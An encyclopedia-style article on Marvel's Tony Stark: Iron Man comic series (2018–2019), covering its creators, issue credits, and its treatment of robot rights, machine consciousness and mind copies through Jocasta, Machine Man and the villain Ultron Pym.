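# Tony Stark: Iron Man and "The Ultron Agenda": machine consciousness and robot rights in a Marvel series (2018–2019)

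## The series, its authors and the characters it inherited

*Tony Stark: Iron Man* is a superhero comic that Marvel Comics published in nineteen issues between June 2018 and December 2019. Dan Slott led the writing, and Valerio Schiti drew most of it. Its hero, Tony Stark, is an engineer and industrialist who fights as Iron Man in powered armor he designed. He is also a founding member of the Avengers, Marvel's best-known team of heroes. When the series opens, he has just come back from what everyone took for his death, with a partly artificial body and a restored mind. He runs a company, Stark Unlimited, where robots work alongside people. The plot concerns whether the robots are persons with rights, and whether Stark is still the same man he was before his apparent death. In a closing storyline, "The Ultron Agenda", a villain merges humans with machines by force. The story continues in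 a sequel, *Iron Man 2020*.

### What Slott and Schiti wanted from it

Slott came to Iron Man after ten years of writing *The Amazing Spider-Man*, where reaching issue 800 had been one of his last goals. Marvel was relaunching many of its titles under the banner "Fresh Start". In *A Fresh Start for Tony Stark*, an interview on Marvel's site (Thomas, 2018), Slott promised big action, "high-concept sci-fi premises" and a book that would get "wonderfully weird". He told the pop-culture site Nerdist that it was "somewhere between Rick & Morty and Black Mirror", the first an anarchic cartoon comedy and the second a series of bleak television dramas about technology. He wanted a light tone, and in a promotional trailer quoted in GoCollect's *Open the Doors of Stark Unlimited in Tony Stark*, he compared reading the comic to visiting "a theme park for your head". Schiti mostly wanted to draw armor,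 with hundreds of suits modeled partly on Japanese robot cartoons and racing cars.

Robot rights don't come up in either interview. Slott did tell Thomas that Jocasta, a robot from the old Avengers comics, would return, but he only named her in a list of returning characters. So it's unclear how much of the later argument about machine minds he had planned at the start.

Slott also told Thomas that Tony would face a "devious" business rival whose identity would be "a big clue to where we're heading". The rival turned out to be Sunset Bain, who in a 1984 comic rules the America of 2020 through her company. Johnston (2018), in *Tony Stark*, a news item on the comics site Bleeding Cool, had already noted in March 2018 that 2020 was only two years away and that Arno Stark, the Iron Man of that old story, was due to appear. In October 2019 Marvel's *NYCC 2019* (2019) announced the sequel, with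 Arno, Tony's long-lost brother, as the new wearer of the Iron Man suit. Slott's hint from eighteen months earlier fits that ending well, so he probably had it in mind from the start, but the hint doesn't show that he had also planned the debate about robot rights.

Slott also promised Nerdist that "everything counts," meaning that the series would not discard anything from fifty-odd years of Iron Man comics. He added that people who knew only the films could start with this series. They could, but the plot relies heavily on stories from 1968, 1977, 1984, 2015 and 2016.

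### Who made which issue

Most of the dates and names below come from listings that Marvel releases shortly before an issue goes on sale, which sites such as Graphic Policy reprint. Those for the two issues by a guest team come from Comic Book Roundup's index of *Tony Stark* reviews.

| Issues | Storyline | On sale | Writers | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | *Self-Made Man* (title of the collected volume) | from 20 June 2018 | Dan Slott | Valerio Schiti; Gang Hyuk Lim on 5; some art by Max Dunbar |
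| 6–11 | "Stark Realities" | 21 November 2018 to 22 May 2019 | Slott, with Jim Zub on 9 and 10 | Schiti, with some art by Paolo Villanelli |
| 12–13 | Tie-in to *War of the Realms*, a company-wide crossover | between late May and late July 2019 | Gail Simone | Villanelli |
| 14 | "The One-Step Program" | 24 July 2019 | Slott, Zub | Schiti |
| 15 | Lead-in to "The Ultron Agenda" | 21 August 2019 | Slott, Zub | Juanan Ramirez |
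| 16 | "The Ultron Agenda", chapter 1 | 18 September 2019 | Slott, Zub | Schiti |
| 17 | Chapter 2, "Compatible Parts" | 23 October 2019 | Slott, Christos Gage | Francesco Manna |
| 18 | Chapter 3, "Inner Conflict" | 20 November 2019 | Slott, Gage | Paco Medina |
| 19 | Finale | 18 December 2019 | Slott, Gage | Manna |

Slott, Zub and Schiti worked together on only one of the four chapters of "The Ultron Agenda", issue 16, although people usually credit them with the whole story. Gage co-wrote the other three chapters, and Schiti drew none of them.

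The mistake probably began with Marvel's *This September, The Ultron Agenda Begins*, which announced the storyline under those three names. Marvel then advertised issue 17 to shops with the same team but changed it before publication, as Bleeding Cool's *Now Christos Gage Joins Dan Slott on Tony Stark* reported at the time. Graphic Policy's *Preview* (2019) of the issue and Comic Crusaders' review of the printed comic, *Tony Stark Iron Man #17*, both credit Slott and Gage, with Manna on art. CLZ, a collectors' database, lists Slott, Gage and Medina on issue 18, and Atomic Books' shop listing, *Tony Stark Iron Man #19* (2019), names Slott, Gage and Manna on the finale. The old credit survives in the bookshop Abbey's *Tony Stark* listing, which names only Slott and Zub as writers of the paperback. Comic Book Roundup's overview of the series lists only one writer per issue, so it omits both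 Zub and Gage.

Zub also joined before the Ultron storyline. In *I'm Co-Writing IRON MAN!*, he gives issue 9 as his first. He seems to have been brought in because the series was running late, with issue 11 slipping five weeks. Johnston, in *Jim Zub to Co-Write Tony Stark*, explained that Zub would write the scripts from Slott's plots. If they kept to that arrangement, the events of the Zub issues are Slott's and much of the wording is Zub's. DC Public Library's *Tony Stark, Iron Man* record for the second collected volume also lists Jeremy Whitley as a writer, but not which issue he worked on.

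Marvel collected the series in four paperbacks: *Self-Made Man* (January 2019), *Stark Realities* (June 2019), *War of the Realms* (October 2019) and *The Ultron Agenda* (June 2020). The last contains issues 15 to 19, so many readers count issue 15 as part of a storyline that officially starts with issue 16. Sources disagree about where the first volume ends. Marvel's *Tony Stark* (2019) page lists issue 6 as the last, while *Tony Stark* (2019) on hoopla, a library lending service, lists issue 5. Issue 5 is almost certainly right, because hoopla's summary of the second volume opens with the return of a giant robot, Arsenal, which happens in issue 6. A single hardcover containing all nineteen issues and the six of *Iron Man 2020* followed in March 2021.

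### Ultron, Jocasta and Machine Man

Roy Thomas and John Buscema introduced Ultron, the oldest of the machines, in *The Avengers* in 1968, at first as a hooded stranger and an issue later as a robot. His origin followed in issue 58. Hank Pym, a scientist and founding Avenger who can shrink to the size of an insect, had used his own brain patterns to make a thinking machine. It turned on him as soon as it woke, improved its own body and hypnotized him into forgetting he had built it. Marvel's *How Hank Pym Merged with Ultron* (2025) traces Ultron's lasting hatred of Pym and fixation on Janet Van Dyne to those brain patterns. Van Dyne, the Avenger called the Wasp, was Pym's girlfriend and later his wife. Pym's guilt over Ultron helped end their marriage.

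In the old comics, Ultron's mind started out as a copy of Pym's, or at least of its patterns, yet the characters all take for granted that Ultron is a different person who wants different things.

Jim Shooter and George Pérez created Jocasta in 1977. Ultron built her to be his bride and patterned her on Janet. She is named after the mother whom Oedipus unknowingly married in Greek myth, a grim joke because Pym is the nearest thing Ultron has to a father. Jocasta broke with Ultron and served for years with the Avengers. In Slott's first issue, she works as Chief Robotic Ethicist of Stark Unlimited.

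Jack Kirby created Machine Man, also in 1977. The robot has a serial number, X-51, and a human name, Aaron Stack. The story that matters most for Slott's plot is a 1984 miniseries, *Machine Man*, in which he wakes in the year 2020. Sunset Bain's company, Baintronics, runs everything, and her enforcer is a new Iron Man, Arno Stark. Marvel's *Who Is Arno Stark?* (2020) describes Arno as caring more about human supremacy than about sentient life. At that point he shared little with Tony beyond a surname. A storyline in the *Iron Man* series of 2012 made them brothers. Arno is the natural son of Howard and Maria Stark, who hid him away because of a wasting illness, and Tony is their adopted son. By 2018, Slott therefore had a villain with a family grievance and an existing link to the year 2020.

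### How Pym and Ultron became one being

The villain of "The Ultron Agenda" is Ultron Pym, a single being combining Ultron, the robot introduced in 1968, and the man who made him. The two merged by accident in a 2015 book, *Avengers: Rage of Ultron*.

Ultron was attacking Earth and turning living things into extensions of himself. The Avengers had a device of Pym's that could shut down Ultron's mind. They planned for Pym to keep Ultron talking while the Vision, an android hero who can pass through solid matter, slipped inside the robot's body and used the device. The plan partly worked. Ultron cried out in pain, and Pym instinctively put his arms around him. At that moment the Vision came out of Ultron's body, and Pym passed into it and stayed there. Starfox, a hero who can sway emotions, then made the new creature feel love for itself in place of Pym's old self-loathing. It gave up the attack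 and fled into space.

When Ultron Pym returned to the Avengers, he told them that Hank Pym was in control. Janet realized that he was lying. Ultron had become the dominant personality, feeding on Pym's worst habits of thought. The Avengers shut him in an empty suit of armor and sent it into the sun, but he survived. The episode shows that a being's own report proves little about whose mind is behind it, and it gives readers reason to doubt what Ultron Pym says in 2019, when he comes back convinced that merging humans with robots would produce the highest form of life.

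### How Tony Stark fell and came back

Tony's own trouble began before his death. Lyons (2019) recalls in *Marvel Gives Iron Man New Armor* that while Matt Fraction was writing *Invincible Iron Man*, a series that began in 2008, Tony stored his mind in a computer and later loaded it back into his head. He kept the same body throughout, but the story set a precedent for treating Tony himself as something a machine could hold.

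In *Civil War II* (2016), Marvel's heroes fight over whether to punish people for crimes that have only been predicted. Tony leads one side and Carol Danvers, Captain Marvel, leads the other, and she strikes him down. Lyons says that she killed him. Marvel puts "death" in quotation marks, which is closer to how the comics treated it, since what was left of Tony could still be brought back.

While Tony was gone, a teenage inventor, Riri Williams, took over as the armored lead of *Invincible Iron Man* in November 2016, and the same issue introduced an artificial intelligence in his likeness, according to VerseDB's page on the series. The AI appeared as a hologram.

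Tony's return took eight issues, *Invincible Iron Man* 593 to 600, which ran from October 2017 to May 2018 as "The Search for Tony Stark". Crushing Krisis' *Iron Man, Tony Stark* describes it as a search for Tony's consciousness, with Riri and the reformed villain Victor von Doom among the searchers. The man who came back had, in Marvel's words, "a complex mix of organic and inorganic parts", along with a newly "downloaded" brain. The last phrase is imprecise, since an organ can't be downloaded, but it evidently means that the contents of his mind came from a record. Lyons calls him an android, artificial in both body and mind, but Marvel's description doesn't support that, because some of his body is still flesh.

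Four weeks after issue 600, *Tony Stark: Iron Man* began with its hero back at work.

### Consciousness, personhood and the copy question

Three ideas run through the series, and its characters often slide from one to another in mid-argument.

*Consciousness* means having experiences of any kind. A smoke alarm reacts to a fire but presumably feels nothing, while a person who burns a hand both reacts and feels pain. The question of whether Jocasta is conscious is whether she feels anything, such as pain or pleasure, regardless of how she behaves.

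*Personhood* is the moral or legal status of a being that has rights and is owed moral consideration. It doesn't always go together with consciousness. A business corporation is a person in law, able to own property and go to court, though nobody supposes that it has feelings. Most countries still treat dogs as property in law, even though dogs almost certainly have feelings. So a robot might be conscious and have no rights, or a legislature might grant rights to a robot without anyone knowing whether it feels anything.

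The *copy question* is whether a dead man rebuilt from a record of his mind is the same man or a new being who resembles him. It concerns Tony more than the robots. Suppose a woman loses her wedding ring, and the jeweler, who kept the mold, casts another in the same kind of gold with the same engraving. Some people would wear it and think no more about it. Others would say that it's a lovely ring, but not the one her husband put on her finger. They agree on every fact about the metal but disagree about whether being the same ring depends on pattern or history.

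Whether a replacement is the original or a copy hardly matters for a ring, but for a man it decides whether his friends got him back or met a stranger with his memories. The view that pattern is enough also has trouble with duplicates, because a jeweler with a mold can cast two rings, and they can't both be the lost one. The comics had already given Tony a duplicate. Fandom, a reader-written encyclopedia, has separate entries for Tony Stark and the Tony Stark A.I. in its cast list for the fourth part of "The Search for Tony Stark". Anyone who thinks that the restored Tony is the original because he has Tony's memories and manner needs to explain why the hologram wasn't.

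One could reply that the restored man has a body, part of it living tissue, and that if this tissue survived from the old Tony, he is physically continuous with Tony in a way the hologram never was. It is unclear how much this continuity matters, and the reply would not help someone whose whole body was new.

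## Robot rights at Stark Unlimited: issues 1 to 14 (June 2018 to mid-2019)

When Tony Stark set up his new company, he asked Jocasta to write rules for how it should treat robots. She is its Chief Robotic Ethicist, a job that AIPT, a comics review site, describes as making sure that robots get the "rights, dignity and fair treatment all sentient beings deserve". Andy Bhang, an engineer who joins the robotics division in issue 1, reports to her, and Tony follows her protocols even when a monster is wading toward Manhattan.

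### A beat in place of orders

Bhang has been working on a way for machines to share a task without any of them being in charge. According to Marvel Database, Fandom's wiki on these comics, each AI thinks up its own solution and the group gravitates toward the best one. Tony likes the idea enough to buy Bhang's company. In the first trial at Stark Unlimited, Bhang sets some of the firm's robots to arranging birthday supplies. Four minutes later, the robots are in pieces and the presents are on fire.

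Then Fin Fang Foom, a giant dragon, rises out of the East River. Tony shoots a pod of microscopic armored robots into its bloodstream but releases only one, which he steers toward the brain by remote control. Antibodies surround the robot. The pod holds plenty more, but Tony has never found a way to make them work together while following Jocasta's protocols.

Bhang solves the problem by remembering a humiliating loss at robot soccer twenty-five years earlier, when a young Tony beat Bhang's team 24–0 while the dance track "Get Ready for This" played. Bhang now realizes that Tony's robots had been keeping time to the music, so he has Jocasta play the same song through the lead robot's speaker. Tony releases the swarm, which moves to the beat as it fights off the antibodies. He reaches the brain stem and destroys a disk that a villain had used to control the dragon.

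The protocols apparently rule out a chain of command, in which one machine's orders override another's judgment. Bhang instead coordinates the tiny robots with a beat that they all hear at the same moment, and each robot works out its own move. This leaves the question of consent open, because nobody asks the robots whether they want to fight inside a dragon. That may not matter if machines so small have no experiences or wishes.

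Slott returned to the idea on a larger scale in issue 4. Irwin points out in *Individuality is the Key to Teamwork in Tony Stark* that the heroes win because they pool their ideas as a team, while their opponents from Baintronics are a hive mind with only one idea.

Jocasta's rules have a more personal effect in issue 2, where her first task is to release Friday, the AI who runs Tony's armor, and give her a robot body. According to AIPT's 2018 review, the story treats putting any AI in a suit as immoral. That view is understandable, since an AI built into armor goes into every fight its wearer chooses.

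The same issue shows that Jocasta isn't at ease as a robot. She comes to the staff cafeteria disguised as a human by a hologram, and Bethany Cabe, the head of security, exposes her in front of everyone. Jocasta's partner, Machine Man, has no sympathy and accuses her of turning her back on robots. Comic Watch's *Self-Made Man* (2018) calls his attitude "diet racism", though members of minorities have often made the same kind of complaint about each other, and it isn't obviously wrong.

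### The Uncanny Valley and the quarrel over eScape

Issue 3 follows Machine Man to the Uncanny Valley, a secret bar for robots only. The bar is named after the robotics term for the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. Its customers include HERBIE, the Fantastic Four's old robot. Much of the scene is jokes, but it also shows that some of Marvel's robots socialize with each other and want as little to do with humans as possible. Machine Man now refuses to wear the synthetic flesh that once let him pass for a man.

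Tony's new virtual world, eScape, enrages him. Players enter it by putting on a mask shaped like Iron Man's, and inside they can go anywhere and be anyone. Computer-run characters, which gamers call non-player characters, fill its streets. For the first test, Tony invites his staff and their friends and families and has them hunt one another through the crowd. According to Comics: The Gathering, another review site, players earn cash for shooting a human player and a strike for shooting an AI, and three strikes put them out of the game.

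So the players have to tell people from programs by their behavior. Multiverse of Color calls this a Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The strikes also give the AI characters some protection, which fits Jocasta's ethics, though not much if a player can shoot two of them and carry on.

Machine Man makes two separate complaints, which he tends to shout together. One is "robo-cultural appropriation". Cultural appropriation usually means that members of a powerful group take the customs of a weaker one, and he thinks humans do this when they treat cyberspace as a playground. The other is that eScape's AI characters are "slaves" who exist to amuse people. Screen Rant's *Iron Man Accused of 'Robo-Cultural Appropriation'* reports both complaints and notes that he calls the whole thing an "abomination".

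The slavery charge is much more serious than the appropriation charge. Keeping conscious beings as targets in a shooting game would be monstrous, whereas humans enjoying a virtual world is at worst rude to robots if nobody is harmed. Johnston, in *Is Iron Man Appropriating Robo-Culture?*, objects to the appropriation charge on the grounds that Tony may be an artificial life-form himself by now, which would make the culture partly his. That might excuse Tony, but it wouldn't excuse his customers.

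The Controller, a villain who takes over people's minds with disks like the one Tony found in the dragon, sees a use for this anger. He already controls Bethany Cabe, and he uses her to let Machine Man into the test with a master key. Machine Man starts wiping out the AI characters. According to Geek Vibes Nation, the last remaining player, an unnamed woman through whose eyes readers have seen most of the game, beats him. She turns out to be Jocasta, in the human form she had tried on in issue 2.

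According to Baumgartner, in *Line Holds and Unreality in Tony Stark*, the artists disguised this by drawing eScape with colored outlines in place of black ones, while giving the mystery player's hands the black outlines and natural coloring of the real world. Readers, too, took her for human because she looked more real than her surroundings. A machine had therefore won a contest in telling humans from machines. Her win is little evidence of whether Jocasta feels anything, since the game tested only behavior, but there was no better evidence that the other players were human.

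Afterward she and Tony talk about whether he lost his soul when he came back partly artificial. She also leaves Machine Man and moves into Stark Unlimited. Tony uses what he learned from the attack to improve eScape, the product Machine Man wanted to destroy.

### eScape opens to the public

By issue 6, anyone who can afford the mask can log on. Jocasta uses it more than most, because in the virtual world she has a human body and can live an ordinary human life. Slings & Arrows, a site that reviews graphic novels, singles out her virtual walk to work each morning.

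The Controller then tricks players all over the world into killing real people who they think are digital enemies, as AIPT explains. Tony's mind ends up inside eScape while his body sits motionless outside. In issue 8 he notices that his attackers are humans under someone's control, and he switches to non-lethal force. AIPT's reviewer enjoyed the moment, but it fits a little awkwardly with Jocasta's protocols, since Tony held back because he learned that his attackers were human.

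Jocasta asks Machine Man for help, since he still has his key. He agrees, and Marvel's *run:SYS_ANALYSIS; print_asset(The Complete History of Machine Man)* credits him with helping to save Tony's life. Tony designs a new suit of armor inside eScape, defeats the Controller with it in issue 11 and shuts down the virtual world.

During the chaos, eScape's corrupted operating system, Motherboard, erased Friday's programming. Tony wants to restore her from a backup. Jocasta calls this negligent and says the original Friday would still be dead. According to Marvel Database, this quarrel is why Jocasta leaves the company and returns to Machine Man.

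This is the copy question again, but now a robot is arguing against copies. If Jocasta is right about Friday, she ought to say the same of her employer, whose mind was also restored from a record. Tony has a motive for disagreeing, because if restoring a back-up doesn't bring someone back, he isn't Tony Stark. But Jocasta's charge of negligence doesn't depend on that argument. An employer who takes less care of his staff because he keeps back-ups is behaving badly even if the back-ups are perfect. By issue 15 Tony admits that she was right about how he treats AIs.

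Issue 11 also makes Tony's own case harder. According to Black Nerd Problems' *Identity Crisis*, he recalls that he is new right down to his cells. That seems to rule out the idea that some living tissue from the old Tony carried him through, though it depends on how the new cells got there. Marvel Database describes his biology "rebooting" itself while he was in a coma, which sounds like a drastic version of the way any body replaces its cells. AIPT describes him building a new body cell by cell, which is closer to the jeweler casting a second ring.

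His birth mother, Amanda Armstrong, takes the news badly and begins to doubt what Tony is and who she is. Her reaction makes sense. Howard and Maria Stark raised him, so Amanda shares no childhood memories with him, and her tie to Tony was that he had come from her body. If every cell is new, that tie is gone, even though his friendships survive. Bhang, who has been seeing her, considers leaving the company with her. Tony's best friend, James Rhodes, stands by him, and is better placed than most to do so because he came back from the dead by a similar process a few months before.

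Tony doesn't seem to learn much caution from any of this. Although his memories are his only proof that he is Tony Stark, in issue 14 he removes the memory of a recent "cyber-bender" and stores it on a hard drive, which a spy promptly steals.

### Reform, militancy and the wish to be human

Jocasta's approach gets results. Friday gains a body, Tony changes his designs, and the game penalizes players for shooting AIs. Machine Man achieves nothing comparable, but he is right to question whom she works for. Jocasta supervises Bhang but has no authority over Tony, and her protocols cover one company only for as long as its owner chooses to follow them. When she and Tony finally disagree about something he badly wants, she can only resign.

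She also helped to build eScape, and it gave her the human life she had longed for. An ethicist who needs the product that much isn't the best judge of whether its characters are slaves. During the test she remarks that she is more or less a non-player character herself, but she doesn't object to what Tony is doing.

Machine Man sees the danger more clearly but behaves far worse. Geek Vibes Nation thought his motives made the most sense of any villain's so far, "even if he is insane". If the characters in eScape are persons, he has massacred the people he came to free. Otherwise, he has wrecked a video game that had no slaves in it. He could answer that death is better than a life spent as a target. Some human slaves have thought so, but they were choosing for themselves, and he never asks the characters what they want. He also undermines his case by using a key from the Controller, who enslaves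 people.

None of that refutes his belief that robots shouldn't have to become like humans to count. The best statement of this view is The Middle Spaces' *"I AM A MAN!" Machine Man, Robot Desire and Racial Assimilation* (2013), which predates the series. As a child, the essay's author loved robots who want to be human, but later came to see in them a wish to join the white middle-class America of popular culture. The "human" the robot wants to become in these stories is nearly always white. The stories also let a robot earn, through effort and good behavior, an acceptance that society still denies many humans.

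The essay's main example is a 1982 story in which Machine Man tells Jocasta that he copes by wearing false skin and a wig and passing for a man. She is reluctant to live that way. In the essay's reading, Ultron is the opposite extreme, a caricature of a Black militant whom the good robots can fight to prove themselves. Machine Man's legal standing at the time also depended on being counted as human. According to Comic Vine, a congressional hearing spared him from destruction after concluding that he was a de facto human.

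Slott swaps the two characters' positions, so that Jocasta now passes as human and Machine Man scorns her false skin. This answers part of the essay's complaint, because Machine Man finally tells Jocasta, who aspires to be human, that a robot needn't. Schiti answers another part by drawing Jocasta's image of her human self in eScape as a brown-skinned woman with locs, a choice that Black Nerd Problems praised.

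The same review also shows how the old fault survives. It compares Machine Man to Malcolm X, then corrects this to "RoBoTep", a pun on a mocking name for a certain kind of loud Black nationalist. The joke fits the character because Slott has a ranting extremist who kills other AIs make the case against assimilation, and readers can enjoy him without taking him seriously. The Middle Spaces had made a similar complaint about *Nextwave*, the 2006 comedy in which Machine Man picked up his contempt for "fleshy ones", and Johnston thinks Slott's version sounds like the *Nextwave* one.

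Jocasta's longing is harder to judge. A robot can want to taste food or feel the sun without believing that robots who can't are worth less. But Jocasta puts on the hologram because she expects her colleagues to accept her more readily if she looks human, and in that scene the human is certainly the standard. By issue 14 she is asking Tony's brother Arno to rebuild her with more human-like organs, so the story has moved closer to what the essay objected to.

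### How the critics took it

Reviewers noticed the robot-rights plot from the start and mostly wanted more of it. Bleeding Cool's *Advance Review* (2018) said it would be clumsy as an allegory of slavery but worked as one about people learning to take seriously a grievance they had first found laughable. AIPT's review of issue 3 called the plot the "heartbeat" that kept the series interesting. Slings & Arrows praised Slott for asking when an AI deserves respect as an individual, a side of Iron Man that it said nobody had really explored. That may be fair for Iron Man, but Machine Man's comics had dealt with the subject since the 1970s.

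Reviewers mainly complained that the series gave robot rights too little room. Monkeys Fighting Robots called Jocasta the best character in the first volume but said the book barely explored her dilemma. Comics: The Gathering had liked issue 3, but by issue 14 its reviewer thought the fights left no room for philosophy, and called the latest visit to the Uncanny Valley "excruciating". The site's later *Iron Man 2020 #1 Review* called the whole treatment of AI rights "simplistic and unsatisfying".

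That's harsh on the quarrel over Friday's back-up, in which both sides have something at stake, but fair to the end of the eScape story. Players have killed innocent people all over the world, and AIPT's review of the collected volume complained that Tony seems able to pay his way out of trouble, while Slings & Arrows saw only "glib apologies" and some finger-pointing. Critics disagreed widely about issue 11, with the seven on Comic Book Roundup giving it between 4 and 9 out of 10 and an average of 6.3.

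## The congressional hearing and "The Ultron Agenda": issues 15 to 19 (August to December 2019)

Issue 15 opens with Tony testifying to Congress about the damage and deaths caused by his virtual world, eScape, over which some critics thought he had got off lightly. His chief questioner, Senator Miles Brickman, soon moves on from eScape itself. According to ComicBook.com's *SPOILER Returns in Tony Stark* (2019), the hearing turns to how sentient AIs are and how far they should be held responsible for their own decisions.

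This affects how much of the blame is Tony's. A manufacturer is responsible for a faulty toaster, but courts don't jail a mother for her grown son's crimes. If eScape's software could make its own decisions, it would share the blame. That would help Tony, but it would also be hard to regard software that can be guilty as a mere product.

Brickman then presents an earlier AI with Tony's personality as an exhibit. It is probably the hologram that helped Riri Williams while Tony was gone. In Comic Watch's *Tony Stark Iron Man #15*, the reviewer enjoyed seeing this backfire on the senator, since the program is as charming as the original. It also undercuts Brickman's position, because once people at the hearing start arguing with the program, they are treating it as a witness rather than an exhibit.

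Tony then tells Congress that he may be an artificial intelligence himself. The news spreads at once, and robots protest. Comics: The Gathering admired the honesty of his testimony, which shows how unsettled the law on AI rights is. The testimony is also reckless, because it gives a hostile senator grounds to doubt that Tony is legally a person and that he is really Tony Stark. He can own his company only if both are true.

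### The pulse

While Tony testifies, two old Avengers, the Vision and Wonder Man, arrive at the team's abandoned mansion, believing that he has asked for their help. The Vision is the android from the 2015 story, and Wonder Man is a human hero whose recorded brain patterns were the model for the Vision's mind. Either Jarvis, the Avengers' butler, or a cyborg with his face lets them in and stuns them. They next appear fused into a single body, which attacks Tony and Janet Van Dyne, now a couple, on their way to dinner. The creature wants to remove Tony from "the equation" and carry Janet off.

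Tony stops it with an electromagnetic pulse, which burns out electronics. He has a Tony AI running in his armor, presumably the one from the hearing. Black Nerd Problems' *Am I Robot?* points out that he knows the pulse will fry it. Nerdiest Kid You Know's *THE ULTRON AGENDA*, a reader's blog with the fullest summary of these issues, adds that the pulse kills hundreds of robots. Some of them were presumably the demonstrators. Janet is captured anyway.

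In Tony's defense, Janet was in danger and he had little time to think. He also took the blast himself and had to reboot afterward, so if he is a machine, he risked his own life along with the robots' lives. But unlike them, he chose the risk. It's hard to believe he would have fired a weapon that killed hundreds of humans in the street to stop one attacker, given how careful he was with the Controller's human victims in issue 8.

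Tony may have assumed that he could restore the dead from back-ups. If so, he was repeating what he did with Friday, which led Jocasta to resign. He now concedes that she was right about how he treats AIs, and he bitterly calls himself "a rebooted copy of a copy of a copy". He seems to regret the deaths sincerely, but only after the fact, and Black Nerd Problems thought it took him "very little soul searching". Tony believes that machine minds count, but he sacrifices them when someone he loves is in danger.

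### What Ultron Pym wanted

Janet wakes in a glass tube and learns that the false Jarvis works for Ultron Pym, who has half of her former husband's face. In the 2015 attack, Ultron saw anything human in his victims as an obstacle. By 2019, according to Marvel, he no longer wants to reject or suppress Pym, and he has decided that joining humans with robots would produce the ultimate form of life. He considers himself the first success. In issue 16, he claims to be a perfect union of his two halves in body and mind, according to *Henry Pym (Earth 616)*, a copy of Marvel Database's entry on Pym.

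He therefore wants to fuse a human and a machine at the molecular level into one body with something of each, rather than turn humans into machines. This threatens robots as much as people, since a fused robot doesn't remain itself either.

While Tony and Andy Bhang are trying and failing to separate Wonder Man and the Vision, Tony works out that Ultron Pym is collecting humans together with the robots patterned on them. The Vision's mind came from Wonder Man's, and Jocasta's came from Janet's. Black Nerd Problems liked that Tony reaches this conclusion through the characters' histories. Ultron Pym probably expects two minds of the same design to fit together (issue 17 is titled "Compatible Parts"). He plans to merge Janet and Jocasta into a companion who shares his condition. According to ComicBook.com's *Marvel Makes a Disturbing Change to Iron Man* (2019), she would be the first female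 of his new order.

Tony needs Machine Man's help to find Jocasta. Machine Man is drinking at the Uncanny Valley, a bar where Tony isn't popular after the hearing, and Tony's arrival starts a fight. Machine Man tells him that Jocasta is at Baintronics, but by the time they reach it, Ultron Pym has beaten the guards and taken her. Arno sends them to the tunnels under Avengers Mansion.

There they find the people Ultron Pym practiced on, an army of humans and robots fused into badly mutated bodies. Tony, Janet and Machine Man mock Ultron Pym to stall him. Tony taunts him about his jealousy over Janet until he gets stuck in a loop.

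Ultron's jealousy over whom Janet is dating shows that Pym's reactions have survived, but it doesn't establish that Pym is alive inside him. A robot has no obvious reason to mind, but Ultron has been fixated on Janet since 1968 because of the brain patterns he started with, and a good imitation of Pym would be jealous too.

Tony gets both women clear just before the machine fires, and the beam hits him instead. Issue 16 ends with his flesh and armor fused into one body.

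Marvel had advertised a different story. Its announcement, *This September, The Ultron Agenda Begins*, promised a robot uprising led by Machine Man rather than Ultron, and added that the AIs "might be in the right". Machine Man leads no uprising in these issues, and from issue 16 on he fights at Tony's side. Even the paperback's blurb, on the page for Marvel's *IRON MAN* (2020), raises the question of whether he is a bigger problem than Ultron. The uprising comes only in the sequel, according to Marvel's later article on Arno Stark. Readers who bought issue 16 for an argument about robot rights got a rescue mission instead, and nothing really follows up the protest in issue 15 until 2020.

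### Jocasta's choice and Ultron's

Jocasta was at Baintronics to change her body. Marvel's listing for issue 15 describes her as choosing to leave her robotic body behind and "upgrade to biological parts". Issue 16 opens with her and Arno in the middle of this work, talking about reality and artificial minds. Comic Watch's *Tony Stark Iron Man #16* notes that both feel incomplete and trapped by labels. Then Ultron Pym breaks in to reclaim his bride.

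Arno's procedure and Ultron Pym's would both give Jocasta living tissue. She asked for Arno's, and expected to wake up as herself, with her own memories and plans. Ultron Pym's would have left neither Jocasta nor Janet in existence, and even if Jocasta had wanted it, she couldn't have consented for Janet.

Her choice may not have been entirely free. She had wanted for some time to look human so that her colleagues would accept her, and she had entrusted herself to a rival company with its own interest in robots. But people often change their bodies for mixed reasons, and we don't usually conclude that someone else may decide for them. If pressure from human society undermines her choice, the remedy is to reduce the pressure or give her better advice, not to kidnap her.

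Jocasta still blames herself. In a line from issue 18 that a reader quotes on Comic Book Roundup, she asks whether this is her punishment for wishing to be more human. Her wish determined where Ultron Pym found her, but he came for her because of the mind he had given her in 1977, and he would have wanted her whatever her body was made of.

Machine Man makes the best gesture of the storyline in issue 17, when he gives his own arms and legs to Jocasta, who is too badly damaged to fight. She then attacks Ultron Pym from behind. Although Machine Man had scorned her for wanting to be less of a robot, he gives her his most robotic parts without arguing about it or asking her to give up her plans.

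### The fight inside Tony

James Rhodes, who fights as War Machine in armor like Tony's, has been too traumatized to wear the suit. He puts it on in issue 17 and, according to the blog's summary, mows down some of the fused victims before he reaches Tony. The story spends little time on this, although the victims were kidnapped people and robots whom his friends were trying to cure. Back at the lab, Bhang and Dr. Shapiro, another of the firm's scientists, find a way to separate Wonder Man from the Vision, and both heroes then join the battle over Fifth Avenue.

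Tony is harder to treat, because flesh and metal have mixed all through his body. In issue 18, Dr. Shapiro uses Pym's old technology to shrink Janet and an Iron Man that Tony steers by remote control. They enter Tony's body to mark which parts are machine, so the doctors know what to remove. Ultron Pym shrinks and follows them. Monkeys Fighting Robots' *More Troubles On The Horizon With TONY STARK* preferred these scenes to the street battle and praised the care Paco Medina took in drawing the blood cells drifting around the fighters.

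The task depends on someone being able to distinguish the man from the machine. While he is in there, Tony discovers something about himself that horrifies him. He throws everyone out of his body and puts on his original armor, the Mark 1, which is too primitive for Ultron Pym to take over.

In issue 19, Bhang and Dr. Shapiro turn their separation ray on the fused army. Tony reveals that he has been a simulation all this time. Ultron Pym could have gone on fighting, but he gives himself up so that nobody will separate him from what is left of Hank Pym.

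### What became of Pym and the victims

According to the blog, the ray heals all the victims. In Marvel's 2025 account, however, the humanity of the people Ultron Pym merged died in the process, and their human consciousness remained only as "an advanced simulation". *Henry Pym (Earth 616)* cites issue 19 for the same finding and applies it to Pym. Fusion only imitated the human half, so the real Pym died in 2015, and Ultron had been walking around in his corpse since then.

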